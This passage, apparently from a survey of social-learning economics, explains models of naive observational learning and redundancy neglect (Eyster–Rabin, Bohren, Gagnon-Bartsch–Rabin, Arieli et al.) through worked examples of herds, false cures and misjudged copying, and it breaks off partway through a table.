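If all eight people in the first two periods announce +1, or 2 to 1 for the same state, each person in period 2 must have had a signal of −3, because they had already heard evidence worth +4 from period 1. The evidence therefore totals 4 − 12 = −8, which is 256 to 1 against the state that all eight favour. A naive observer would think it was 256 to 1 in favour.

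*The Limits to Imitation in Rational Observational Learning* (Eyster and Rabin, 2012), an earlier draft, works through the same case with three people per period. If all six people in the first two periods are 90 percent sure of a state, an observer who reasons correctly concludes that the other state is 729 times as likely. She doesn't need to know who moved first, as long as she knows that people move three at a time. With two people per period, the same unanimity would lead her to consider both states equally likely.

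With four people per period, an observer in period 4 puts weights of +1, −3 and +9 on the announcements from periods 3, 2 and 1, and in period 5 the weight on each first-period announcement is −27. Observers who use the correct weights still converge on the truth. The most recent announcements always have a positive weight and are usually more extreme than earlier ones, so contrarian beliefs arise only when confidence grows too slowly. But the large weights magnify mistakes, so someone in period 5 who misremembers one first-period announcement by 0.1 shifts her own total by 2.7.

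Anti-imitation does not depend on exact announcements, as a restaurant example in the 2012 draft shows. Diners arrive three at a time and can eat at A, at B or at home. Each has a signal for A, an equally strong signal for B, or no signal, and goes out only if she is at least as confident as one signal would make her. In the example, one diner goes to A in the first period and two stay at home, then all three stay at home in the second. The first period reveals one signal for A. Anyone in the second period with no signal, or with a signal for A, would have followed the first diner to A, so all three must have had signals for B. With three signals for B and one for A, every diner in the third period goes to B, even if her own signal favours A. A herd therefore begins at B, although no earlier diner ate there.

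### Milder forms of redundancy neglect

Eyster and Rabin's 2010 model has fully naive observers, but a crowd can go wrong even if observers make a much smaller error. In the 2013 draft, they define redundancy neglect using a number of predecessors, $N$, and an overweighting factor, $c > 0$. Suppose the $N$ people just before an observer all raise their log odds by the same amount $z$, while earlier announcements and her own signal stay the same. She neglects redundancy if her own log odds then rise by at least $(1+c)z$.

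For instance, with $N = 10$ and $c = 1$, she treats the last ten people as two independent witnesses. A correct observer in a single queue would raise her log odds by $z$, and a fully naive one would raise them by $10z$, which corresponds to $c = 9$.

Eyster and Rabin prove that if everyone neglects redundancy in this sense and nobody anti-imitates, then with positive probability everyone becomes certain of the false state. They assume that signals of any strength can occur and that people respond to their own signals, but only to a limited degree.

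The proof resembles the one for the naive queue. Take $N = 2$ and $c = 1$, let positive log odds favour the falsehood, and suppose each person gives her own signal its proper weight. If the last two people both announced at least 2, the next two start from at least 4, so each can receive a contrary signal worth 1 and still announce at least 3. The following two start from at least 6, so each can receive a contrary signal worth 2 and still announce at least 4. The pair after that can withstand contrary signals worth 3. Stopping the climb would take ever stronger contrary signals, and there is some chance that none arrives. A smaller $c$ slows the climb but doesn't prevent it.

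This also holds if people greatly overweight their own signals, so stubbornness does not protect a crowd from redundancy neglect. But the theorem sets no lower limit on the probability of error, which could be tiny. It also covers only crowds in which everyone makes the mistake, although Eyster and Rabin conjecture that people need only make it on average. Someone whose predecessors all acted on their own information is right to count them separately.

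In the abstract of the 2013 draft, Eyster and Rabin say that the probability of confident error is arbitrarily high in some environments, and the draft contains an example in which it comes close to 1. In the published abstract, they say only that the probability is positive.

### Doctors and an ineffective medicine

In the example, doctors treat a disease with infinitely many possible medicines. Each medicine is good with probability $k$. A patient recovers with probability 20 percent on a good medicine and 10 percent on a bad one. Each doctor practises for one period and then retires. Later doctors know what she prescribed to each patient, but not which patients recovered.

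The first doctor tries medicines at random until a patient recovers. A recovery is twice as likely on a good medicine as on a bad one, so it doubles the odds that the medicine is good. Each failure multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.9, or 8/9. Five failures after the recovery leave the odds slightly above where they started, and six leave them slightly below, since $2 \times (8/9)^6 \approx 0.99$. After six failures, she does better to try a new medicine.

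A later doctor who sees colleagues prescribing this medicine knows that they would have kept prescribing it through five failures anyway, so she learns almost nothing from their continued use. Suppose a doctor has an even chance of getting another patient after each one. Most doctors then see too few patients to reject any medicine, and Eyster and Rabin calculate that on average 63 doctors try a bad medicine before one rejects it. About 31 of these doctors use it at least twice without abandoning it. A doctor who reasons correctly and sees the first doctor and 31 followers all stay with the medicine should still abandon it after six failures of her own, although even a good medicine fails 80 percent of the time.

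Eyster and Rabin compare two histories of a drug they call Deppisol. In history A, one doctor uses it on all four of her patients in period 1. In period 2, all eleven doctors who have patients try it. Nine never abandon it, and two give it up after six patients each. In history B, nobody uses Deppisol in period 1. In period 2, four doctors with two patients each try it, and three of them switch after the first patient.

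Deppisol has more supporters and fewer defectors in history A, in both periods, but the evidence for it is stronger in history B. In history A, a correct doctor can infer one recovery and twelve failures, which gives odds of about 0.49, so she should switch. In history B, she can infer one recovery and three failures, which gives odds of 1.4, so she should use the drug. In history A, the drug's early popularity explains its later popularity, so the later doctors' choices are little evidence in its favour.

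A naive doctor takes every colleague who stays with a medicine as evidence of another recovery. If she sees 32 doctors stay with it, she keeps using it through 188 failures in a row. Eyster and Rabin also consider doctors who discount the evidence from their colleagues by a fixed factor of any size. With a factor of 1,000, the doctor still keeps using the medicine through 129 failures in a row. As the number of patients per doctor becomes very small, the first medicine that happens to coincide with a recovery remains in use forever.

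That first medicine is probably bad if most medicines are bad. If one in ten is good, the first recovery comes from a bad medicine 82 percent of the time, and if one in a hundred is good, 98 percent of the time. Doctors who reasoned correctly would always settle on a good medicine eventually, because one of them would see enough patients to reject a bad one. These percentages come from an extreme case, with few patients per doctor and few good medicines. The example also depends on doctors not sharing their results, since anyone who could see how all the earlier patients fared could count recoveries.

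Eyster and Rabin introduce the example with the history of mercury, the leading treatment for syphilis from the 16th to the early 20th century. Mercury was costly and poisonous, and some military doctors who kept good records noticed that patients with little or no treatment did better. The case fits the theory if doctors relied on their predecessors' prescriptions. But Eyster and Rabin say the evidence on whether mercury worked is inconclusive. Nobody ran a randomised trial, and doctors chose who received it. Some thought the sickest patients could not tolerate mercury, and withholding it from them would have made it look better than it was. Doctors also had their own reason to prescribe it, a theory that the salivation and urination it caused would flush out the disease. The history illustrates how a doubtful treatment could survive for four centuries, but it isn't evidence that redundancy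 neglect was the reason.

### Counting paths through a network

Eyster and Rabin show that confident error is possible in a wide range of settings, but not how likely it is in each. Dasaratha and He (2020), in *Network structure and naive sequential learning*, calculate that probability exactly for naive observers in any pattern of observation. They assume normally distributed signals with a mean of +1 in one state and −1 in the other, and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in both.

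Their naive observer multiplies each announcement she observes by a weight between 0 and 1 and adds the results to her own log odds. A weight of 1 corresponds to the naive inference described earlier, and a lower weight means that she underestimates the precision of the other person's signal. When every weight is 1, a signal counts in her belief once for each path of observation that carries it to her. Ida's signal can reach Lea directly, through Jon or through Kay, so a naive Lea counts it three times. In the single queue, the first signal can reach the fourth person along four paths: directly, through the second person, through the third, or through both. This matches the weight of 4 that the doubling rule gives. When weights are below 1, each path counts for the product of the weights along it.

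A naive crowd learns the truth only if each person's share of all the paths shrinks to zero as more people join. Dasaratha and He show that this fails if everyone beyond some point gives the people she observes a total weight above 1 by some fixed margin, as happens when each person fully trusts just two others. In one case they give, the crowd does learn, because each observer gives her immediate predecessor a weight of 1/2, the one before a weight of 1/4, and so on, halving each time, so that all earlier signals get equal weight. Early signals dominate if the weights fall off any more slowly, while any faster decline makes old signals fade, so people never accumulate enough evidence.

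The probability of error is easiest to see when everyone observes all her predecessors and gives each the same weight $q$. Each step down the queue then multiplies the weight of earlier signals by $1 + q$, instead of doubling it. Beliefs always converge to certainty, and the probability that they converge on the falsehood is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{q+2}{q}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. This probability rises with $q$. Someone who pooled $n$ independent signals correctly would be wrong with probability $\Phi(-\sqrt{n}/\sigma)$, so an endless naive crowd is only as accurate as $(q+2)/q$ people who pool their signals. With full weight on everyone, that is three people. With a weight of 0.1, it is 21.

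The next table gives the results of Dasaratha and He's formulas for $\sigma = 2$. At that value, a person with only her own signal leans the right way 69 percent of the time.

| Weight on each predecessor | Fifth person favours the truth | Tenth person favours the truth | Crowd becomes certain of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6% | 80.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.5 | 85.1% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| 0.25 | 83.6% | 92.0% | 6.7% |
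| 0.1 | 76.2% | 85.7% | 1.1% |

Naive people who give less weight to each other learn more slowly at first but end up right more often, because more independent evidence enters before the crowd settles on an answer. The fifth person does worse with a weight of 0.1 than with a weight of 1, but the tenth does better. At a weight of zero the benefit disappears, because people learn nothing from each other and 31 percent remain wrong.

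Dasaratha and He measure a network's density by the weight $q$, which is not quite the everyday meaning of how many others people observe. For random networks, where each link either exists or not, they have simulations instead of a proof, and these suggest the same result. *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2019) also supports it, since subjects gained less accuracy from watching others on dense networks than on sparse ones. Under DeGroot's averaging rule, density makes no such difference in large networks, because each person's weights add up to 1 however many people she listens to. Naive observers in a queue, by contrast, give more total weight to others with each person they observe.

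Division into groups has a similar effect. Dasaratha and He put odd-numbered people in one group and even-numbered people in the other, and let everyone give more weight to her own group. If people announce exact beliefs, the two groups always end up agreeing. But for the same average weight, a more divided crowd is less likely to agree on the falsehood, because its members form strong beliefs more gradually.

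The groups can disagree forever if people see only each other's choices, not how confident they are. Suppose that every odd-numbered diner so far has gone to A and every even-numbered diner to B. The next odd-numbered diner sees equally many people at each restaurant but gives more weight to her own group, so she leans towards A. This lean grows as the queues lengthen, and the chance that a private signal will overturn it shrinks so fast that, with positive probability, none ever does. Each group then becomes certain that its own restaurant is better, even though both see the same choices and reason by the same rule. Dasaratha and He note that correct observers would almost surely end up agreeing, even in a random network split in this way.

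## True hypotheses that naive observers always abandon

In the naive queue, a crowd becomes certain of a falsehood only if its earliest signals happen to mislead. In a working paper first circulated in 2015, Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin study a setting where the earliest signals almost never mislead, and find that naive observers can still go wrong. Whether they do depends on the true state and the choices available to people, and hardly at all on luck.

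In the model, a large generation of people acts at the same moment in each period. Each person has a private signal of limited strength and sees how many members of the previous generation chose each action, but not what earlier generations did or how anyone's choice turned out. Members of generation 1 have nobody to watch, so they act on their own signals. Some of those signals are misleading, but in a large generation they occur in almost exactly the expected proportion, so the share of people choosing each action reveals the state. Generation 2 therefore learns the truth with near certainty. From then on, no private signal is strong enough to outweigh what people infer from the crowd, so beliefs follow a practically fixed path.

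A correct observer in generation 3 would understand that generation 2 knew the state, and would copy its choices. A naive observer thinks that each member of generation 2 acted only on her own signal. If there are two states and everybody wants the same thing, this mistake does no harm, because people acting alone are also more likely to choose an action in the state where it is best than in the other. With more states or differing preferences, generation 3 may fail to learn the state, even though generation 2 knew it. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin call this unlearning.

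### Two projects

Their introductory example has investors choosing between two projects. A pays either $l$ or $h$ and B pays either 0 or $m$, where $0 < l < m < h$. In a 2016 version of the paper, A pays 500 or 1,000 dollars and B pays 0 or 700. Each project's two payoffs are equally likely, and the projects' payoffs are independent. When investors use only their own signals, more of them choose A when its advantage is larger, and a majority chooses A only if A is better. The shares for generation 1 in the table are invented, but they satisfy both conditions.

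| True payoffs of A and B | A's advantage | Generation 1 choosing A | Generation 2 choosing A | What generation 3 believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 0 | 1,000 | 98% | 100% | 1,000 and 0 (true) |
| 500 and 0 | 500 | 92% | 100% | 1,000 and 0 (false) |
| 1,000 and 700 | 300 | 80% | 100% | 1,000 and 0 (false) |
| 500 and 700 | −200 | 30% | 0% | 500 and 700 (true) |

Suppose the true payoffs are 1,000 and 700, and each generation has a hundred investors. Eighty members of generation 1 choose A. That split is about 1,270 times as likely under the true payoffs as under the next best candidate, 500 and 0, so generation 2 is almost sure that A is better by 300 dollars, and all hundred of its members choose A.

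Generation 3 sees a hundred choices of A. A correct observer would realise that generation 2 would have chosen A unanimously however small its advantage was. She would conclude that A is better, give each of the three states in which it is better a probability of one third, and choose A. A naive observer treats the hundred choices as a hundred independent signals. Each choice of A is 0.98/0.80, or 1.225, times as likely when the payoffs are 1,000 and 0 as it is in the true state. Over a hundred choices, that gives odds of about 650 million to 1 against the true state, which generation 2 knew. Generation 3 also chooses A unanimously, so every later generation sees the same choices and makes the same mistake.

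Naive and correct observers behaved the same way in a queue where each person saw only the one just before her. Here each generation also sees only the one before it, but the hundred people it observes all learned from the same crowd. Observers also can't tell from those people's choices how sure they were, or how much better they thought A was.

The investors still pick the better project, so the false belief does them no harm unless a decision depends on the size of the gap. An investor who believes that A is worth 1,000 dollars more than B would pay an extra 800 dollars to get into A, and would end up 500 dollars worse off than with B.

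She would see no sign of the error in the data. If the payoffs were 1,000 and 0 and everyone acted alone, a hundred choices of A in a row would happen 13 percent of the time. So the objection that a learner with a wrong model should notice the mismatch has little force here.

### Which beliefs can last

The condition for a stable belief compares two sets of shares. Let $P_\omega(a)$ be the share of people who would choose action $a$ in state $\omega$ if everyone relied on private signals, and $T_\omega(a)$ the share who choose it when everyone is certain that the state is $\omega$. A naive generation that follows one certain of $\omega$ sees the shares $T_\omega$. It becomes certain of the state $\omega'$ with the highest value of

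$$\sum_a T_\omega(a)\,\log P_{\omega'}(a).$$

This is the log likelihood per person of the observed choices, computed as if everyone had acted alone. The best-fitting state maximises it, and also has the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the observed shares. A belief in $\omega$ can last only if $\omega$ is the best-fitting state. If it isn't, Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin call $\omega$ an abandoned state, meaning that public beliefs never settle on it, even when it is true.

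When everybody takes the same action, the formula picks the state in which that action would be most popular among people acting alone. If everyone has the same preferences, everyone in a generation that is certain of a state takes the same action, and each such action is best explained by only one state. There can therefore be no more lasting beliefs than there are actions. With two projects that each have ten possible payoffs, there are a hundred states but at most two lasting beliefs. Earlier models did not run into this limit because they usually grouped all states in which the same action is best, which is enough if the only question is what to choose.

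Naive observers also abandon some true states in an ordinary queue, where each person sees everyone ahead of her and signals can be of any strength. Suppose the payoffs are 1,000 and 700, and people far down the queue are nearly certain of this. They almost all choose A, and each A raises a naive observer's log odds for payoffs of 1,000 and 0 rather than 1,000 and 700 by log 1.225, about 0.20, so she eventually abandons the truth. In a queue, however, luck matters again, because early signals help determine which stable belief people reach. People may therefore become certain of a false state even when the true one is stable.

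### When the same belief wins whatever is true

When people's preferences differ, there may be only one stable belief. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin illustrate this with farmers deciding whether to plant a new seed, an example inspired by studies of Indian farmers learning about high-yield rice and wheat. The seed makes money on one type of soil, salty or non-salty, and loses as much on the other. Seventy percent of farms have salty soil. Half the farmers have evidence about which soil the seed suits, and that evidence is right 80 percent of the time. The others keep their old seed. Each village sees how many farmers in the previous village planted the new seed.

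Suppose the seed suits only the less common, low-salt soil. In village 1, 19 percent of farmers plant it, of whom 12 points are farmers on low-salt soil with correct evidence and 7 points are farmers on salty soil with misleading evidence. If the seed had suited salty soil, 31 percent would have planted it. The farmers in village 2 work out the truth, and the 30 percent on low-salt soil all plant the seed. The farmers in village 3 expect to see either 19 or 31 percent planting, so they conclude that the seed suits salty soil. In a village of a hundred farmers, 30 plantings favour this conclusion by odds of 32 to 1, and in a village of a thousand the same proportion favours it by about $10^{15}$ to 1.

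From then on, every farmer makes the wrong choice. Those on salty soil plant a seed that fails there, and the farmers it would help don't plant it. Village 4 sees 70 percent planting, which is closer to 31 than to 19, and draws the same conclusion. The villages would reach the same belief if the seed did suit salty soil, and in that case they would be right. The mistake disappears if more than about 61 percent of farmers have evidence of their own, because village 1 would then plant at a rate closer to village 2's.

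In this case a careful farmer could notice that something was wrong. If the expected rate were 31 percent, the chance of seeing at least 70 plantings among a hundred farmers would be less than 1 in $10^{14}$. But she could notice this only from village 4 onwards, because farmers in village 3 saw almost exactly what they would expect if the seed suited salty soil.

### Beliefs that never settle

Sometimes no state meets the condition for a stable belief. In an example that Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin admit is contrived, a market receives its goods on the same day every week, but shoppers don't know which day. Arriving on delivery day is worth 1, arriving the day after is worth 0.9, and on any other day the shelves are empty. Each shopper has a signal that indicates the delivery day with probability 2/3 and the day before it with probability 1/3. Her expected payoff is 2/3 if she goes on the day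 her signal indicates, and $2/3 \times 0.9 + 1/3 \times 1$, or about 0.93, if she goes one day later. So shoppers who act alone go one day later than their signals indicate, and two thirds of them arrive the day after delivery.

Suppose the goods arrive on Thursday. In the first week, most shoppers come on Friday, and onlookers correctly infer that delivery is on Thursday. The next week, everyone comes on Thursday. Naive onlookers still expect most people to come a day late, so they now infer a Wednesday delivery. Everyone then comes on Wednesday, the week after on Tuesday, and so on around the week. Shoppers infer the correct day again every seventh week, and in five weeks out of seven they find empty shelves.

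The cycle continues because each week's shoppers know where the previous crowd went but not what it found there. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin also prove that every setting has at least one state that, when true, naive generations come to believe again and again.

### Exaggerated gaps between options

The two-project example is a case of a more general result. Suppose everyone has the same preferences, the qualities of the options are independent, and each signal concerns a single option, with higher signals indicating higher quality. Naive observers then become certain that the best option has its highest possible quality and every other option has its lowest. With three restaurants and five possible quality levels for each, there are 125 states, and naive observers can become certain of only three of them.

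The popular option really is the best one, but it may be only slightly better. People who think the alternatives are as bad as they could be will wait too long or pay too much for the popular one. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin don't expect unanimous crowds in practice, since prices and tastes differ. They claim that social learning increases the market share of the better option, and that naive observers take the increase as a sign of higher quality. DeGroot's averaging rule doesn't produce this effect, because an average can't be more extreme than the opinions being averaged.

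In financial markets, exaggeration can also lead people to the wrong option. Suppose investors divide their money between two equally risky assets. They know the average return on one, and the other returns $r$ percentage points more. Someone who knew $r$ would put $50 + 5r$ percent of her money into the second asset. Investors who rely on their own signals put in $58 + 4r$ percent on average, because they started with high hopes and their signals move them only part of the way. (These formulas are invented to show the mechanism.)

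If $r$ is 4, generation 1 invests 74 percent in the second asset. Generation 2 learns $r$ and invests 70 percent, which is the right amount. Generation 3 thinks the 70 percent reflects private signals, infers that $r$ is only 3, and invests 65 percent. The next generations invest 59, 51, 41, 29 and 14 percent, and generation 9 invests nothing in the better asset. If $r$ were above 8, the share would rise to 100 percent instead. In the full model, too, demand keeps moving in the direction of its first revision, so high initial hopes make investors more likely to abandon a good asset. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin connect this momentum with a 2017 analysis of house prices by Glaeser and Nathanson, which suggests that price trends continue partly because buyers draw naive inferences from past prices.

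### A false cure

Naive observers can also adopt a treatment that most of them should refuse. In one example, patients choose among several unproven treatments or do nothing. Some are so sick that they always try something. The rest have mild cases and should accept a treatment only if it is fully effective. No treatment is fully effective, though one is slightly less bad than the others.

Generation 2 learns this. Mild patients do nothing, and all the desperate ones choose the least bad treatment. To naive onlookers in generation 3, the many who abstain are evidence against every treatment, but the agreement among the desperate is evidence for the one they chose. Let $\lambda$ be the share of desperate patients. Let $P_1$ be the shares of people who would make each choice on their own signals if the least bad treatment worked, and $P_0$ the shares if no treatment worked. Generation 3 comes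 to believe in the false cure if

$$\left(\frac{P_1(\text{treatment})}{P_0(\text{treatment})}\right)^{\lambda} > \left(\frac{P_0(\text{abstain})}{P_1(\text{abstain})}\right)^{1-\lambda}.$$

Suppose two patients in ten are desperate and choose a treatment that doesn't work, while the other eight abstain. If people acting alone are 1.25 times as likely to abstain when nothing works, the eight abstentions give odds of about 6 to 1 against the treatment. If there are only two treatments, people acting alone might choose this one 30 percent of the time if it didn't work and 42 percent of the time if it did. The two desperate patients' choices then give odds of about 2 to 1 in its favour, and onlookers correctly reject it. With ten treatments, the shares might be 6 and 24 percent. The same two choices then give odds of 16 to 1, so the overall odds from each group of ten patients are about 2.7 to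 1 in the treatment's favour. In a large population, these odds multiply until onlookers are nearly certain that it works.

Everyone then takes the treatment, including the mild patients, who would be better off without it. Unanimity confirms the belief for the next generation.

The number of options matters because agreement is more surprising when people had more to choose from. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin prove that, however few patients are desperate, naive observers come to believe in the false cure if there are enough treatments. With a single treatment they never do, because even they know that desperate patients would take the only one available. As in the example of the doctors, the proof assumes that nobody sees how earlier patients fared, which is a strong assumption for a treatment that works or fails quickly.

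The 2016 version adds that naive observers who don't know how reliable private signals are will overestimate their reliability, because they think a crowd agrees because each person has strong evidence. They may then put too much trust in the advice of a single doctor or financial adviser who has so far only been following others.

### Coarse inference, where similar observers learn the truth

Overweighting early signals does not always lead to false certainty. *Social Learning with Coarse Inference* (Guarino and Jehiel, 2013) studies people who choose one after another, each seeing a private signal and the earlier choices. They understand how the overall distribution of actions varies with the state, but not how each person's choice depended on what she had seen. If they can choose from a continuous range of actions, they give early signals more weight than correct observers would, as people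 in the naive queue do, but they eventually learn the true state and choose the right action.

The difference comes from the frequencies people expect. *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (Jehiel, 2026) describes the general theory behind coarse inference, in which a person groups many situations together and expects people to behave in each of them as they do on average across the group. That average must be the true one, weighted by how often each situation occurs. Naive observers instead expect the frequencies that would arise if everyone acted alone, and Eyster and Rabin's model doesn't require these to match what people really do.

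In the example of the two projects, a naive investor expects 80 percent of people to choose A if the payoffs are 1,000 and 700, and 98 percent if they are 1,000 and 0, so unanimity persuades her that the gap is large. Over many generations, however, almost everyone chooses A in both states. An investor whose expectations had to match that record would find unanimity about equally likely in either state, so she would conclude that A is better but learn almost nothing about how much better.

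Correct averages do not always lead to the truth. Guarino and Jehiel find that inefficiencies persist indefinitely when people have a limited set of actions, even if signals can be arbitrarily precise. According to the abstract of an earlier version, *Social learning with coarse inference*, beliefs do not converge to the truth in that case.

Observers who use coarse inference also need to get the correct averages from somewhere. Jehiel has in mind a long learning process in which new participants receive statistics on how people behaved in many earlier rounds. This is plausible for a question that comes up repeatedly and eventually gets an answer, such as how crowded good and bad restaurants tend to be. If people face a question only once, no such record exists, and nothing corrects an observer who assumes that everyone acted alone.

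## Misjudging how much others copy and how much they know

Naive observers act as if nobody else copies. People can also make a smaller version of this mistake, or they can overestimate copying, as someone who has heard of herds may do by dismissing a whole crowd as copying. *Informational herding with model misspecification* (Bohren, 2016) describes this range of errors with a single number.

### How much others copy

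In Bohren's model, people choose one after another between two options, and the two possible states are equally likely at the start. A share $p$ of them are watchers, who see all earlier choices and combine them with their own signals. The rest are loners, who act on their own signals alone, either because they cannot see earlier choices or because they draw no conclusions from them. Watchers cannot tell other watchers from loners. They believe that the share of watchers is $\hat p$, which may be wrong, and that all other watchers believe the same. Apart from any error in $\hat p$, they reason correctly. Naive inference is the case where $p = 1$ and $\hat p = 0$.

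Bohren proves that there are two thresholds, $\hat p_1$ below the true share $p$ and $\hat p_2$ above it, which separate three kinds of outcome:

- If $\hat p$ is below $\hat p_1$, watchers always become certain of something, and both correct and incorrect learning have positive probability.
- If $\hat p$ is between the thresholds, watchers learn the truth with probability 1.
- If $\hat p$ is above $\hat p_2$, learning is cyclical, with temporary herds on both options.

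The restaurant example shows where the thresholds come from. Suppose that A is better, each private signal is right two-thirds of the time, and half of the people are watchers, who all already choose A whatever their private signals. On average, out of every six people, three are watchers who choose A, two are loners who choose A, and one is a loner who chooses B.

A choice of B can only come from a loner. A watcher therefore counts it as a full signal, whatever she believes about the share of watchers, and it halves her odds for A. A choice of A is harder to interpret. It has probability $\hat p + (1-\hat p)\tfrac{2}{3}$ if A is better and $\hat p + (1-\hat p)\tfrac{1}{3}$ if B is better, so it multiplies her odds for A by

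$$\frac{2+\hat p}{1+2\hat p}.$$

This factor is 2 if she thinks everyone is a loner, 1.25 if she has the share right, and 1.04 if she thinks nine people in ten are watchers.

If the watchers are all at B instead, then out of six typical people, four choose B and two loners choose A. The table gives the average change in the watchers' confidence in both cases, measured in base-2 log odds, so +1 means the odds in favour of the herd's restaurant double.

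| Believed share of watchers (true share 0.5) | Weight of a choice that agrees with the herd | Change per six people, herd at the better restaurant | Change per six people, herd at the worse restaurant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +4 | +2 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | +0.6 | −0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.7 | −1.8 |

Certainty can last only where the change is positive. The change reaches zero at the two thresholds, $\hat p = 0.32$ in the last column and $\hat p = 0.66$ in the column before it.

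A watcher who suspects everyone of copying discounts only the choices that agree with the herd, because somebody who goes against the herd is plainly not copying it. With $\hat p = 0.9$, she needs about twenty choices of A to make up for one choice of B, but she sees only five for each B. Her confidence in A therefore falls, even though A is better and most people choose it. If she discounted all choices equally, she would still learn that A is better, but slowly.

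In this example, a herd starts when one restaurant is two choices ahead, which makes the odds 4 to 1 that it is the better one. The herd usually ends when a second loner chooses the other restaurant. That takes about a dozen people if the herd is at the better restaurant and about half as many if it is at the worse one. The watchers then follow their own signals again until a new herd forms, sometimes at the worse restaurant, and this cycle repeats forever.

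The two errors are not equally dangerous. Bohren shows that $\hat p_2$ is always below 1, so beliefs never settle if watchers suspect enough copying. But $\hat p_1$ can be zero, and then even watchers who ignore copying completely learn the truth. This happens if the true share of watchers is small enough, below one quarter in this example. Even if every watcher chose the worse restaurant, the loners at the better one would still make up more than half of all diners.

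The range of safe beliefs about the share of loners narrows as copying becomes more common. With the same signals and at least a quarter of people watching, Bohren's formulas imply that watchers learn the truth if their estimate of that share is between about 0.7 and 1.4 times the true one. When half of people are loners, any estimate from about 35% to 70% is safe. When only 1% are loners, a watcher who thinks 2% are can become certain of a falsehood.

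In the first row of the table, the herd is at the worse restaurant, B, and a watcher who thinks everyone is a loner would not notice her error. Two thirds of people are choosing B, which is exactly the share she expects if B is better. The suspicious watcher in the last row could find evidence against her model. While the herd is at A and she is confident in A, she expects one person in thirty to choose B, but one in six does.

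Bohren assumes that watchers never revise $\hat p$ because nobody finds out what earlier people had seen. She admits that a single fixed belief shared by everyone is restrictive. Her 2012 doctoral thesis also examines people who start out unsure about the share and learn about it from the choices they see.

The best way to correct a false belief depends on whether people underestimate or overestimate copying. Bohren's example is a parent who sees other parents refusing vaccines for fear of autism, and also hears from health agencies that there is no link. If parents had a correct model, the agencies' evidence would eventually prevail whenever it came out. If parents underestimate copying, delay makes the belief harder to correct. In the first row of the table, the odds in favour of the wrong restaurant double about once every three people, so an authority that waits for sixty more people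 needs evidence about a million times stronger. Once it has reversed the herd, it can usually stop. If parents overestimate copying, timing matters less, but the campaign has to continue indefinitely, because the herd breaks up when the campaign ends. Bohren notes that the example leaves out the effect of one family's vaccination on another's risk.

### How much others know

Bohren's watchers know how good other people's signals are. *The hazards and benefits of condescension in social learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2025) studies people who misjudge this, all in the same way. Each person chooses between two options after seeing all earlier choices, knows that everyone else sees the earlier choices too, and interprets her own signal correctly. The paper calls people condescending if they underestimate how informative other people's signals are.

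Long-run outcomes depend on how often very strong signals occur, because only these can break an established herd. Let $q$ be the probability that a person would give to one of the states based on her signal alone, and let $F(q)$ be the chance that her signal leaves her at $q$ or lower. Arieli and colleagues assume that for small $q$, $F(q)$ shrinks in proportion to $q^\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ means that strong signals are rarer. In the beta distributions they use as an example, the chance that a signal makes someone at least 99 percent sure of a particular state is 1 in 100 when $\alpha = 1$, about 3 in 10,000 when $\alpha = 2$, and about 1 in 100,000 when $\alpha = 3$.

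People believe that the exponent for others is $\tilde\alpha$. Arieli and colleagues prove that if $\tilde\alpha$ differs from $\alpha$, all but finitely many people choose correctly exactly when

$$0 < \tilde\alpha - \alpha < 1 .$$

Under the same condition, the expected number of wrong choices is also finite, which they call efficient learning. People with a correct model do not always meet this stricter standard. When the model is correct, $\alpha = \tilde\alpha$ and all but finitely many people choose correctly, but Rosenberg and Vieille showed in 2019 that the expected number of wrong choices is finite only if $\alpha < 1$.

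### Why slight underrating helps

The case $\alpha = 1$ can be worked out exactly when private beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose that everyone so far has gone to A, everyone has a correct model, and the public belief gives B a probability of $c$. The next diner goes to B only if her own signal leaves A with a probability below $c$. This happens with probability $c^2$ if A is better and $1-(1-c)^2$ if B is better. If she goes to A instead, the odds in favour of A change from $(1-c)/c$ to

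$$\frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{1-c^2}{(1-c)^2} = \frac{1+c}{c},$$

which is exactly 2 more than before. After $n$ choices of A in a row, the odds are therefore $2n+1$ to 1.

If B is better, the next diner breaks the run with probability about $1/n$. The chance that a wrong run reaches $n$ people is then about $1/(\pi n)$, which goes to zero, so no wrong run lasts forever. But the expected number of wrong choices is infinite, because the sum of $1/n$ over all $n$ is infinite. This number grows extremely slowly. Wrong runs that begin with the first diner contribute only four or five wrong choices on average among the first million, so the failure of efficiency at $\alpha = 1$ is mild.

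For other exponents, the same reasoning gives rates instead of exact numbers. Let $c$ be the probability that people give to the herd being wrong after $t$ choices of A in a row. Another choice of A is evidence for A because people think that, if the herd were wrong, the next person would have broken it with a probability of order $c^{\tilde\alpha}$. Each choice therefore raises the log odds of A by about that much, so $c$ shrinks like $t^{-1/\tilde\alpha}$.

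The real chance that the next person breaks the herd depends on the true exponent. It is of order $c^{\alpha}$ if the herd is wrong and $c^{\alpha+1}$ if it is right, since signals this strong seldom mislead. In terms of $t$, the two chances are

$$t^{-\alpha/\tilde\alpha} \quad \text{(wrong herd)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad t^{-(\alpha+1)/\tilde\alpha} \quad \text{(right herd)}.$$

If the chance that someone breaks the herd falls like $t^{-k}$ with $k \le 1$, the chances have an infinite sum and someone eventually breaks it. If $k > 1$, the sum is finite and the herd may last forever. A wrong herd is therefore sure to break if $\tilde\alpha \ge \alpha$, and a right herd can last if $\tilde\alpha < \alpha + 1$. Learning requires both conditions. When $\tilde\alpha > \alpha$, wrong herds also break quickly enough that the expected number of wrong choices is finite.

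The next table applies this to diners whose signals have a true exponent of 1. Beta distributions represent their beliefs about others. The first hundred diners have all gone to A.

| Exponent that diners attribute to others | Their odds for A after a hundred As | Chance the run lasts another hundred, if A is worse | Chance the run lasts forever, if A is worse | Chance the run lasts forever, if A is better |
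|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (overrating) | 4,700 to 1 | 98% | over 95% | nearly 100% |
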